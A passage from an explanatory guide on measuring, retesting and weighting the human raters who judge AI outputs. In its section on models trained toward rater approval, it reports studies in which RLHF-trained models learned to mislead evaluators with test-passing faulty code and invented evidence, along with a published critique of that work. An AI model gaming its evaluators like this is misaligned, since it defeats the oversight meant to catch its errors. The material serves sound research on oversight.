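| **Inconsistency** | | 0.5 | 5 | 0.125 |
| **CWS** | | 28 | 0.8 | 105 |

Gwen's averages for the four letters are 8.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and her overall average is 6. The squared distances from 6 add up to 21, and multiplying by $\frac{2}{3}$ gives a discrimination of 14. Her two scores for each letter differ by one point, which gives an inconsistency of 0.5, so her index is 14 ÷ 0.5 = 28. Hugo's two scores for the same letter differ by 3 points on average, more than the 2.5-point average gap between his scores for different letters. His index of 0.8 is about what random scoring would produce.

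Irene has by far the highest index, but she has scored the letters by their length. She gives her top mark to the letter with the false claim and her lowest to the accurate, warm one. A rater can follow any simple rule this consistently, and the easier the rule is to apply, the higher her index is likely to be. (If she had given the last letter 4 both times, her inconsistency would be zero and her index infinite, so a real test needs more items and repeats.)

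Weiss and colleagues call a high index "necessary but not sufficient" for good performance, and say that a judge who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can also score high. A low index is therefore more useful than a high one. If Hugo can't reliably tell the letters apart, it makes little difference what standard he is trying to apply.

Researchers had previously validated the CWS index mostly by checking whether experts score higher than novices. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because it requires already knowing who the experts are. They therefore tried the index on two tasks with known answers and ranked the participants by CWS and by accuracy. In one, 20 students added and multiplied numbers in their heads under time pressure. In the other, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine places.

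| Ranking compared with the ranking by accuracy | Arithmetic | Putting |
|---|---|---|
| CWS | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Closeness to the group's average response | 0.70 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The index therefore captured differences in skill moderately well without using any correct answers. For the golfers, it used only how far the ball travelled, so someone who hit every ball the right distance in the wrong direction would have scored well.

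Closeness to the group's average did better than the index on both tasks. This supports using agreement, but arithmetic and putting suit it well because everyone was aiming at the same target and the group's average landed reasonably close. Weiss and colleagues recommend substituting the group's answer for the correct one when people do the task reasonably well. A developer can't assume that raters do when fluent mistakes may mislead most of them, and a contested item may have no single target.

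Results with professionals are mixed. Weiss and colleagues cite a study in which ergonomists had higher indices than other professionals when judging workers' risk of arm and hand disorders. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins found no significant difference between the indices of qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the risk in weather scenarios. The index was also unrelated to flight experience. We can't tell from the index alone whether it missed what the pilots knew or whether flying experience hadn't made them better at this judgment.

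### Paying for honest opinions

Raters may also misreport their opinions. A rater who thinks it is unfair to hide the employee's lateness might still approve the letter if the developer pays her for agreeing with other raters and she expects them to approve it.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed a payment scheme called peer prediction to remove this temptation. It works like this:

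1. A rater reports whether she liked a product.
2. The operator of the scheme uses her report to calculate how likely another rater, the reference rater, is to like it.
3. The reference rater reports, and the first rater's score depends on how much probability the calculation gave to that report.

In their example, half of all products are good and half are poor. A good product pleases 85% of raters and a poor one 45%. A rater who dislikes a product will conclude that it is probably poor, but the next rater still has a 54% chance of liking it. If the operator paid the first rater for matching the next report, she would do best to say she liked the product.

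Under peer prediction, the operator instead pays her the natural logarithm of the probability from step 2. The scores are negative, but the operator can add a constant to make the payments positive. A report of "liked" puts the chance that the next rater likes the product at 71%, while "disliked" puts it at 54%. For the rater who disliked it, the scores are:

| Her report | Score if the next rater likes it | Score if the next rater dislikes it | Expected score |
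|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked (honest) | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Liked (false) | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 | −0.75 |

A false report makes the operator's prediction too optimistic, and the penalty when the next rater dislikes the product outweighs the gain when he likes it. The rater doesn't need to do this arithmetic, as long as she trusts the operator to do it correctly.

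The scheme assumes that the operator and the raters share the same beliefs about how common good products are and how people react to them. Each rater's impression must be independent of the others', given the product's quality. Raters must also care only about their expected payment and expect the reference rater to be honest.

Miller and colleagues suggest ways to relax some of these assumptions. The operator can estimate the probabilities from past ratings and model groups with different tastes separately, such as fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies. If raters have unusual beliefs about a product, the operator can ask them to report those beliefs before they see it.

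Collusion is harder to prevent. If all raters always say "liked", each scores −0.34 every time, compared with an average of −0.63 when all are honest, and no rater could gain by being the only one to tell the truth. Honest reporting is also stable under the scheme, but raters who can talk to each other have a reason to collude instead.

The incentive to look at the product is also small in this example. If the other raters are honest, a rater who looks and reports honestly scores about 0.024 points more on average than one who says "liked" without looking. To compensate a rater for £1 worth of effort, the operator would have to pay more than £41 per point, and the payment for a "liked" report would then vary by about £37 depending on the next person's opinion. Miller and colleagues propose averaging over several reference raters to reduce this variation.

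A specialist may even do better by lying. Suppose she notices a false claim in an answer and is 85% sure that the reference rater will miss it and like the answer. Her expected score is −0.64 if she reports that she dislikes the answer and −0.48 if she reports that she likes it. Letting her report her belief about the other rater would restore her incentive to be honest, but the operator would still be checking her against someone who can't see the problem.

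Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, takes a different approach. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people collectively predicted. A standard form of the score is

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share who gave the answer}}{\text{predicted share}}.$$

Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of raters will call it unfair to omit the employee's lateness, but 30% do. Raters who answered "unfair" then score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who answered "fair" score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, although most people chose "fair". Raters also earn points for accurate predictions.

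This can reward honesty because a person's own opinion is some evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the omission unfair should therefore expect her view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, even if she knows she is in the minority. The argument depends on having a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about the spread of opinion and correctly update those beliefs in light of their own views.

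Neither scheme tests knowledge. Under their assumptions, a rater who believes there are 270 presidential electors does best by saying so. If 60% of raters give that answer, the rest give the correct one, 538, and everyone predicted an even split, the wrong answer scores 0.18 and the correct one scores −0.22. The "truth" in Prelec's title means truthfulness. These payments make more sense for judging whether the letter is fair, because there a developer may want only the raters' honest opinions.

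### Finding experts when only experts can recognise them

A developer might look for experts whose moral or aesthetic judgment is better than an average rater's. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* examines how people could find such experts.

In some fields, anybody can check the results. A car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic got the car to start. In other fields, which Nguyen calls "subtle", a novice can't tell good work from bad. His example is number theory, where a valid proof and mechanically generated nonsense look the same to him.

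Novices can still assess a field they can't judge directly if it is linked to one with visible results. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, calls this indirect calibration. Most people can't assess particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work. This gives outsiders a reason to trust particle physics as a field, and so to give weight to its qualifications and its rankings of its own experts.

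Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island when it is both subtle and isolated from any testable field, so that only experts can recognise other experts. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. He allows that some fields may be merely hard to check from outside, and suggests calling these cognitive swamps.

Much of what raters judge can probably be checked only partly against facts. A developer can compare opinions about software design with the faults that appear later, for example. Fewer facts bear on whether it's acceptable for a reference letter to hide an employee's lateness. Someone could find out how often such letters mislead employers, but the answer wouldn't settle how much kindness to the employee should count.

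Michael Cholbi drew a more pessimistic conclusion in 2007. Nguyen sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral expert is someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice.
2. Recognising correct moral advice, or the good reasons behind it, takes moral expertise.
3. People without that expertise therefore can't identify an expert.
4. People with it don't need an expert's advice.

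If all four steps are right, nobody can make use of a moral expert. Nguyen rejects the last step because it treats people as either complete novices or experts with nothing to learn, while most people who ask for moral advice have some judgment and know it has gaps. He describes a person who trusts a friend because she nearly always reaches the same conclusions as he does, but in moments rather than a month. Another person knows he is often insensitive about race, so he defers on that subject to a friend whose judgment he has found sound on other subjects.

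But if people identify experts by checking whether the experts agree with them, they may never recognise someone better than themselves. Nguyen replies that they can also notice how the agreement came about. An adviser's arguments may keep changing a student's mind, and his old views may look naive to him afterwards. A gallery visitor's friend may point out details in a painting that she had missed but can then see for herself. The student and the visitor then have good reason to think that the adviser and the friend judge better than they do.

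A developer could use this when raters discuss contested items. The project lead could record how often a rater's reasons include something he had overlooked and now accepts as important, rather than how often she agrees with him. For the reference letter, she might point out that the employee's next job is driving a school bus, where lateness would leave children waiting. The lead can confirm the job from the request, even if they still disagree about how much lateness matters.

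This method still relies on the lead's judgment, which Nguyen thinks is a serious danger. A racist who looks for moral advice will tend to choose a more committed racist, find the advice convincing and become more confident. The same can happen to diligent, honest people if they use poor judgment to choose advisers and have no independent check. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber.

A rating project lead who mistakes flattery for kindness might promote raters who prefer flattering letters and let them help choose the next group of raters.

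People can't reliably improve their beliefs by listening to everyone equally. Nguyen discusses computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which simulated people let everyone influence them, without filtering for reliability. Their beliefs improved only in simulations where confident people were assumed to be more likely to be right. Without that assumption, listening to everyone spread whichever beliefs people held most firmly.

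Nguyen also discusses Sarah McGrath's argument that morality has nothing like an eye test, which people who disagree could all accept as a measure of who sees well. He concludes that no such public test is possible on a cognitive island. An individual can have good reasons to trust a moral adviser, but those reasons won't convince someone with very different values. A developer can therefore explain why it trusts certain raters on ethical questions, but it can't certify them the way it could certify someone who finds bugs.

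### Telling preferences from mistakes

Watching a rater for longer won't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even knowing how a person would behave in every situation isn't enough to infer what she wants, because her behaviour also depends on how well she pursues it.

They represent a person's preferences by a reward function $R$, which gives a value to each action in each situation. A "planner" $p$ represents everything that turns preferences into behaviour, including her skill, habits and biases. If $\pi$ is her behaviour, an explanation of it is any pair $(p,R)$ for which

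$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the preferences are. Irene, who always gave the longer letter the higher score, could therefore have any of these preferences:

| What Irene prefers | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Longer letters | She picks what she prefers |
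| Shorter letters | She always picks what she likes least |
| Neither | She picks the longer letter out of habit |

All three explanations predict the same verdict on every pair she will ever see, so more pairs can't separate them.

Scientists' usual preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second one, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning "she wants long letters and chooses well" into "she wants short letters and chooses as badly as possible" takes only two minus signs, so the programs are almost the same length. In general, any explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.

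Choosing the simplest explanation may even lead to the wrong one. A realistic account might be that Irene wants fair letters but overrates long ones, especially when she is tired, and it would have to specify the strength of each effect. The three explanations in the table need little more than a description of what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reasonable programming language, explanations like these three are among the simplest. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, citing the many details of human bias and the long failure to find a simple theory of it.

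Choosing between the explanations requires normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people usually choose what they prefer and make random mistakes, but fewer when the difference matters more to them. This rules out the explanation that Irene always picks what she likes least.

The usual method of training a reward model makes this assumption, which works badly when raters make systematic mistakes. If raters keep choosing fluent false answers out of ignorance, the method treats their mistakes as a preference.

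The tests of irrelevant changes also depend on assumptions about what should matter. If a rater always picks the left-hand letter, calling this a bias assumes that the side of the screen shouldn't matter, which almost everyone would accept. It is less obvious whether length, politeness or the employee's age should matter, so the developer should decide which features count as irrelevant, and write down why, before looking at anyone's results.

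People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational. They also cite evidence that these judgments vary between cultures and that a person can change their mind about what is rational. A shared assumption may therefore be good enough for a practical test, but however widely shared, it is still an assumption rather than an observed fact.

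The result matters less when the question has a factual answer. A rater who says that there are 270 presidential electors is wrong whatever she prefers, although her answer alone doesn't show whether she was ignorant, careless or lying. It applies fully when raters judge whether the reference letter is fair, because a rater who chooses the letter that leaves out the lateness may be putting kindness first or may not have noticed the omission.

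The developer can separate those two possibilities by asking her whether the letter mentions lateness. If she says it does, she has misread it. If she says it doesn't, and adds that a reference shouldn't dwell on faults, she probably saw the omission and accepted it. This relies on the modest assumption that she answers honestly and gives her real reason. The developer may still instruct raters to treat such omissions as serious, but doing so sets a policy and doesn't show that their moral judgment was mistaken.

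## Retesting raters as they work and as models change

A rater who passes a test at hiring shows that she can judge certain outputs, with certain tools and within a certain time. The outputs, tools and time limits can all change within weeks. She may also pay less attention as the months go by, or start asking a chatbot for the answers. The developer may also train the model in a way that makes its remaining mistakes harder to notice. It therefore has to keep testing raters for as long as it relies on their judgments.

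### Changes in the work and in the rater

Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. One reviewer said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. The reviewers mostly judge the tone of a reply and whether it answers the question, and they flag only obvious factual mistakes. If OpenAI added factual accuracy to the instructions, a reviewer who had passed a test on spotting flattery would need a new test, because the first one wouldn't show whether she can spot a wrong drug dose.

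The subject and the time limit can change too. In La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, a Spanish mathematician who works on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, says he has done tasks in mathematics, programming and Spanish, in varying formats. Bianet interviewed a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time for each task soon after she started, and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. A rater who passed a test with 30 minutes per item may do much worse with ten. Whenever the instructions change, the developer should compare them with the written statement of competence on which the original test was based, and retest raters if the two no longer match.

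Raters can also become less attentive while the work stays the same. The Project Lily reviewer called the work "very rote", and few people would read the five-hundredth reply as closely as the fifth. Obvious known-answer items hidden in ordinary work can measure this loss of attention. Suppose a rater got 38 out of 40 right at hiring and now gets 30. If she guesses on the items she doesn't read carefully, the share she does read carefully has fallen from about 0.9 to 0.5.

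Some raters do badly on purpose. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. A hiring test would probably miss this, because a saboteur has reason to answer honestly until she is hired. Hidden test items can catch it later. On 40 two-choice items, someone who guesses gets ten or fewer right only about once in a thousand tests, so a score of five suggests that she can tell good answers from bad and is choosing the bad ones. A false belief could also explain such a low score, so the developer should first check that her errors cover unrelated subjects.

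### Raters who hand the work to AI

Cox mainly reports on contractors who lost their OpenAI work because they had used AI to do it. He spoke to three people on various OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand contractors. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that employers let them go for it all the time. Another admitted to using it and shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. These anonymous accounts don't establish how many contractors use AI.

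Cox also obtained a document for the reviewers who check other contractors' work. It tells them not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because detectors "are not reliable", and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They should judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue, and they shouldn't tell a contractor why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The signs they look for include repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work.

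The classic estimate of AI use by crowd workers is now more than three years old. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and on summaries by ChatGPT, then ran it on the 46 new ones. It labelled 21 (46%) as AI-written at a 50% confidence threshold and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. Sampling error alone makes the plausible range wider than their estimate of 33–46%.

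Veselovsky and colleagues also logged keystrokes. Workers typed only five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled ten as AI-written. This is good evidence for the classifier on that task, but they warn that the result may not hold for tasks less suited to a chatbot than summarising.

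Their classifier worked because they had built it for these particular summaries. GPTZero caught only six out of ten summaries that they had generated with ChatGPT. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and a detector catches 60% of them but also flags 5% of the other 900. It will flag 60 people who used AI and 45 who didn't. A detector also needs text, so it can't catch a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on that answer.

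Reviewers' suspicions that raters used AI also need testing. One contractor told Cox that people often post an example in a chat channel and ask whether it is AI. Colleagues usually say it is, but that shows only what they think. A developer could test reviewers by giving them comments that raters wrote under supervision, some with a chatbot and some without, and counting how many they identify correctly.

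### Why consulting a model raises agreement

Rater A, from the earlier example, was right on 90 of 100 items and caught 18 of the model's 20 errors. Now suppose she gets tired and copies the model's verdict on a share $q$ of the items, picked at random. She agrees with the model on all of these and on 74% of the rest, so her agreement rate is

$$q+0.74(1-q).$$

She still catches errors only on the items that she judges herself, which leaves $18(1-q)$ of them:

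| Share of items copied | Agreement with the model | A's accuracy | Model errors caught, out of 20 | Chance that the model is right when A agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 90% | 18 | 97% |
| 50% | 87% | 85% | 9 | 87% |
| 90% | 97% | 81% | 2 | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 | 80% |

The model is right on 80% of the items anyway, so by the last row the developer learns nothing from A's approval, even though her agreement score is perfect. A developer who pays or promotes raters for agreement would be rewarding her for approving everything.

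Copying the model can raise a weaker rater's accuracy. If she is right on 65% of items and the model is right on 80%, copying all its verdicts would raise her accuracy to 80% and improve her test score. But the developer would be paying her for verdicts it could get directly from the model, and she would catch none of the model's errors.

Real raters probably don't copy from a chatbot at random. A rater who consults one only when she is unsure, and overrules it when she knows better, could be more accurate than she or the chatbot would be alone. But she might also consult it mostly on hard items, where it is more likely to be wrong. If she uses a different chatbot from the model under test, her agreement with that model will rise to the extent that the chatbot and the model give the same verdicts.

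### Models trained towards what raters approve

Even a rater who works alone and as carefully as ever can become less accurate, because training changes the outputs she sees. A reward model learns to penalise the faults that raters notice, so training removes more of those than of the faults raters miss. Suppose that raters catch 90% of the faults that appear when a program runs on ordinary inputs, but only 30% of those that appear on unusual inputs. Here are 100 faulty programs from before training and 100 from after it, with invented counts:

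| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fail on ordinary inputs | 80 | 20 |
| Fail only on unusual inputs | 20 | 80 |
| Faulty programs that raters catch | 72 + 6 = 78 | 18 + 24 = 42 |

The raters catch each type of fault as often as before, so they will still catch 78% of faults if the developer keeps testing them on the old model's programs.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured such a change with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). For a reading task, they hired 35 people from Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the one it chose, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was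 correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and collected raters' verdicts on model outputs from before and after training. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output. The answer key for programming came from an average of 34 software tests per problem. The key for reading still depended on human judgment, but it came from three to five people who had answered without a time limit.

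They trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences and once with one based on people's verdicts about similar arguments:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate before and after | Wrong outputs approved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
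| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance on the reading questions.

Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in errors. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts, and the readers used their full three minutes before and after the model's training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result.

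The programming task shows how the evaluators missed the faults. In a pilot, the students checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. After training, the model's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while those from the earlier version typically failed the first. The later programs were also more tangled and harder to read. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions.

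In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the reading results. They examined the code and found that the model saw only the beginning of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, this was too little to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they supplied the whole story, used a newer model and made some other changes, training with the general reward raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

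A version of this critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting inputs short is common in popular training software, and that they hid the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check long articles either. That may describe some rating projects, but their paper presented its setup as standard practice and, according to Chandna and colleagues, mentioned neither restriction.

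The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it is less damaging to the programming result. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if flaws like this explained most of that effect. They also reran only one of the three settings, without human evaluators. Whatever changed the models, the evaluators did worse on the later outputs, so their accuracy on the earlier outputs was a poor guide to their accuracy on the later ones. Both models were small even for 2024, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

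*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with another model. After RLHF, the share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48% to over 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common on one of its benchmarks. The study measured ratings and style, so it doesn't show whether evaluators became worse at spotting errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such pressure will shift AI systems' mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these mistakes may not resemble human ones. If so, test items modelled on human mistakes will gradually become less useful.

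### A retesting procedure

1. Decide which result will halt the work, before anyone sees the scores.
2. Draw fresh outputs from the model that the raters currently judge, on prompts like those in their work, and settle the verdicts by independent facts.
3. Add errors of the kinds that earlier raters missed.
4. Keep some outputs from the previous model for comparison.
5. Have each rater judge some items with an AI assistant and some without.

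The fresh outputs should be a random sample, and someone has to check all of them, including those that look fine, or the key will contain only errors that somebody has already noticed. Outlier has an easier source of candidate test items, because the mathematician in La Nación often has to write prompts on which at least one of the model's two answers contains an error. Someone else would have to confirm each error before it went into a test.

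Errors that raters missed turn up in users' complaints, in software that fails after a rater approved it, and in random rechecks of approved work. New test items with the same kinds of error need a separate score. The developer chose these items because raters had missed such errors before, so a low score on them doesn't mean that raters have become worse at finding errors.

Including the previous model's outputs in a retest helps show whether the raters or the model's errors have changed. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, half the raters can judge the old model's output for a given prompt while the other half judge the new model's, without knowing which model produced it. If raters do as well as before on old outputs but worse on new ones, the model's errors have probably become harder to spot. If they do worse on both, they have probably become less careful.

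To test the effect of assistance, the developer needs items on which the assistant is right and items on which it is wrong. A supervisor should watch the part without assistance. Here is an invented result for one rater:

| | Correct where the assistant is right | Correct where the assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 16 out of 20 | 14 out of 20 |
| With the assistant | 19 out of 20 | 5 out of 20 |

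If the assistant is right on 80% of the rater's ordinary work, its help raises her accuracy from 78% to 81%, but the share of its mistakes that she catches falls from 70% to 25%. A developer who only wants more correct labels might accept this, but one who needs people to correct the model should not.

The same comparison can reveal forbidden use of AI. If this rater's project bans chatbots and her results on the hidden items in her everyday work look like the second row, she is probably using one. This is better evidence than the punctuation in her writing, and it is available even if she only clicks on answers.

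The rule for halting should cover the whole group as well as each rater. Suppose that at hiring the group approved about 30% of faulty programs. At each retest, the developer spreads 100 new faulty programs across the raters and stops using new verdicts on code if the raters approve more than 35. If the true rate is still 30%, the rule will stop the work needlessly about 12% of the time. If the rate has risen to 48%, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the rule will almost always stop the work. The developer should then recheck a sample of the verdicts given since the group last passed a test, because nobody knows when the decline began.

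Frequent retests will fail some competent raters by chance. With a pass mark of 33 out of 40, a rater who is right 90% of the time fails 4.2% of tests. If she is tested monthly, she has a 40% chance of failing at least once in a year. After a failure, the developer can set her new verdicts aside, give her 40 more items and require 66 out of 80 overall. Her chance of failing this combined test at some point in the year is about 8%, while a rater whose accuracy has dropped to 70% still has about a 94% chance of failing it in the first month.

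### Errors that every rater makes

A developer has to look at the results for each item as well as for each rater, because replacing raters one by one doesn't help when they all make the same mistakes. Suppose that there are two groups of 20 raters, and each rater catches 16 of 20 planted defects. In the first group, the misses are spread evenly, so 16 raters catch each defect and a majority vote would find all 20. In the second, every rater misses the same four defects, so no vote or replacement from the same pool would find them. The individual scores are identical in both groups, so the difference shows up only in the results for each item.

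After finding a shared error, the developer can change the conditions for all raters and retest them with new items. For example, it can explain the leap-year rule, let raters run the code or give them more time. Besides missing facts, evaluators' biases can also lead to systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias*.

The harder case is a shared error that nobody has found. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a way to get safe results despite such errors. He considers debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. His starting assumption is that the judge is wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which:

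$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}(\text{the judge is wrong about }x)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ describes how often each question $x$ comes up. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Irving lets Bob choose at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. In theory, Alice can then win only with an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of human answers.

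Suppose every available judge believes that all years divisible by four are leap years. Alice claims that the faulty leap-year function is correct, and the debate comes down to whether 1900 was a leap year. Any judge would say yes, so Alice would win. Under Irving's rule, Bob can mark that question and answer it "no".

The rule can also make Alice lose when she is right. One commenter pointed out that the questions relevant to a narrow claim, such as one about an obscure drug, may be such a small fraction of all questions that Bob can overwrite every answer that matters. Irving's theoretical result also assumes debaters with unlimited ability, and he is unsure how much of it holds for realistic ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

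Irving himself points to a problem with $\mu$. Judges may be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters influence which questions reach the judge, so they could steer most debates into that 1%. A test on ordinary questions would miss this, just as a test on an old model's outputs would miss a new model's faults. But developers can observe which questions the trained debaters raise and draw test items from those.

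Another commenter asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when many questions have no known answer. One reply suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, or raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task and then lowering it a little. The reply admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". A larger team can still share the judge's false belief, and known-answer items cover only questions that facts can settle. If judges get three out of 200 such questions from real debates wrong, their error rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as about 4%, so the test would not justify a developer setting $\varepsilon$ at 1%.

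## Excluding, weighting or reassigning raters after a test

A developer can use a rater's test result to exclude her, give her verdicts less weight, assign her only the subjects she passed, or train her. The best choice depends largely on why she scored badly:

| Use of the result | Works best when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | She is careless or dishonest, or does little better than chance | The developer also loses what she does know |
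| Weight | Several people with independent errors judge each item | It requires a good estimate of each rater's accuracy |
| Assign by subject | Her scores differ clearly between subjects | Every subject needs its own test |
| Train | She lacks a fact or method that someone can explain | It may not work, so she needs a retest with new items |

A developer who excludes raters based on an overall score can lose people who are good at part of the work. Suppose Jonas is right on 90% of coding items and 60% of medical ones, while Kira is right on 60% of coding items and 90% of medical ones. If their work is half coding and half medicine, each is right 75% of the time, and a developer who requires 80% would drop both. If Jonas judges only code and Kira only medicine, each is right 90% of the time.

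Like retakes, testing several subjects gives weak raters more chances to pass by luck. A rater who is right 65% of the time in every subject has a 76% chance of scoring 15 or more out of 20 on at least one of five tests. A developer who assigns work this way needs longer tests or higher pass marks.

Training is worth trying first when many raters lack the same piece of knowledge, such as the leap-year rule, because explaining it takes much less effort than replacing them.

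### Three raters and a weighted vote

Suppose three raters judge each item as sound or faulty, and their errors are independent. Lena is right 90% of the time, and Marco and Nadia are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are:

| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 |
| Lena and one of the others | 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432 |
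| Only Marco and Nadia | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| **Total** | **0.792** |

The majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore Marco and Nadia and take Lena's verdict. A weighted vote does this automatically if a rater with accuracy $p$ gets the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is the log-odds that she is right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that this rule is the best possible when the accuracies are known and the errors independent. Lena's weight is 2.20 and the others' are 0.41 each. Marco and Nadia can't outvote her even when they agree, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time.

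With these three raters, weighting has the same effect as exclusion. But if Marco and Nadia were each right 80% of the time, their weights would be 1.39 each, enough to outvote Lena together, and the weighted vote would be right 92.8% of the time. Excluding them would then lower accuracy by almost three points. Two equally accurate raters add nothing to Lena's verdict if each is right less than 75% of the time.

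Many projects collect only one verdict per comparison, so they have no votes to combine. They can still multiply each verdict's contribution to the reward model's training loss by the rater's weight. Suppose Lena is right 90% of the time, Marco is right 60% of the time, and each judges half of a large set of similar pairs. Without weights, the reward model learns as it would from a single rater who is right 75% of the time. Log-odds weights raise that figure to 85%. Dropping Marco raises it to 90% but halves the data.

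### Wrong weights and shared errors

A developer can only estimate the accuracies. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, use the same three accuracies to show what can go wrong when the estimates are off. Suppose the developer believes that Lena and Marco are each right 80% of the time and Nadia 60%. Any two of them can now outvote the third, so the weighted vote becomes a plain majority vote. The developer expects it to be right 83.2% of the time, but it is right 79.2%.

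Errors of that size are common on short tests. On ten items, someone with Marco's accuracy scores at least 80% about one time in six, and someone with Lena's scores 80% or less about one time in four. On 40 items, the first chance falls below 1% and the second to about 4%. A perfect score would give an infinite weight, but the correction for perfect scores in $d'$ also prevents this.

Bai, Wang and their co-authors also find that if the estimates are right on average, the developer gets the accuracy she expects on average and loses little by not knowing the true values. But the top scorers on a short test usually had some luck, so their raw scores tend to be too high. The researchers find that overestimating a rater usually does more damage than underestimating her.

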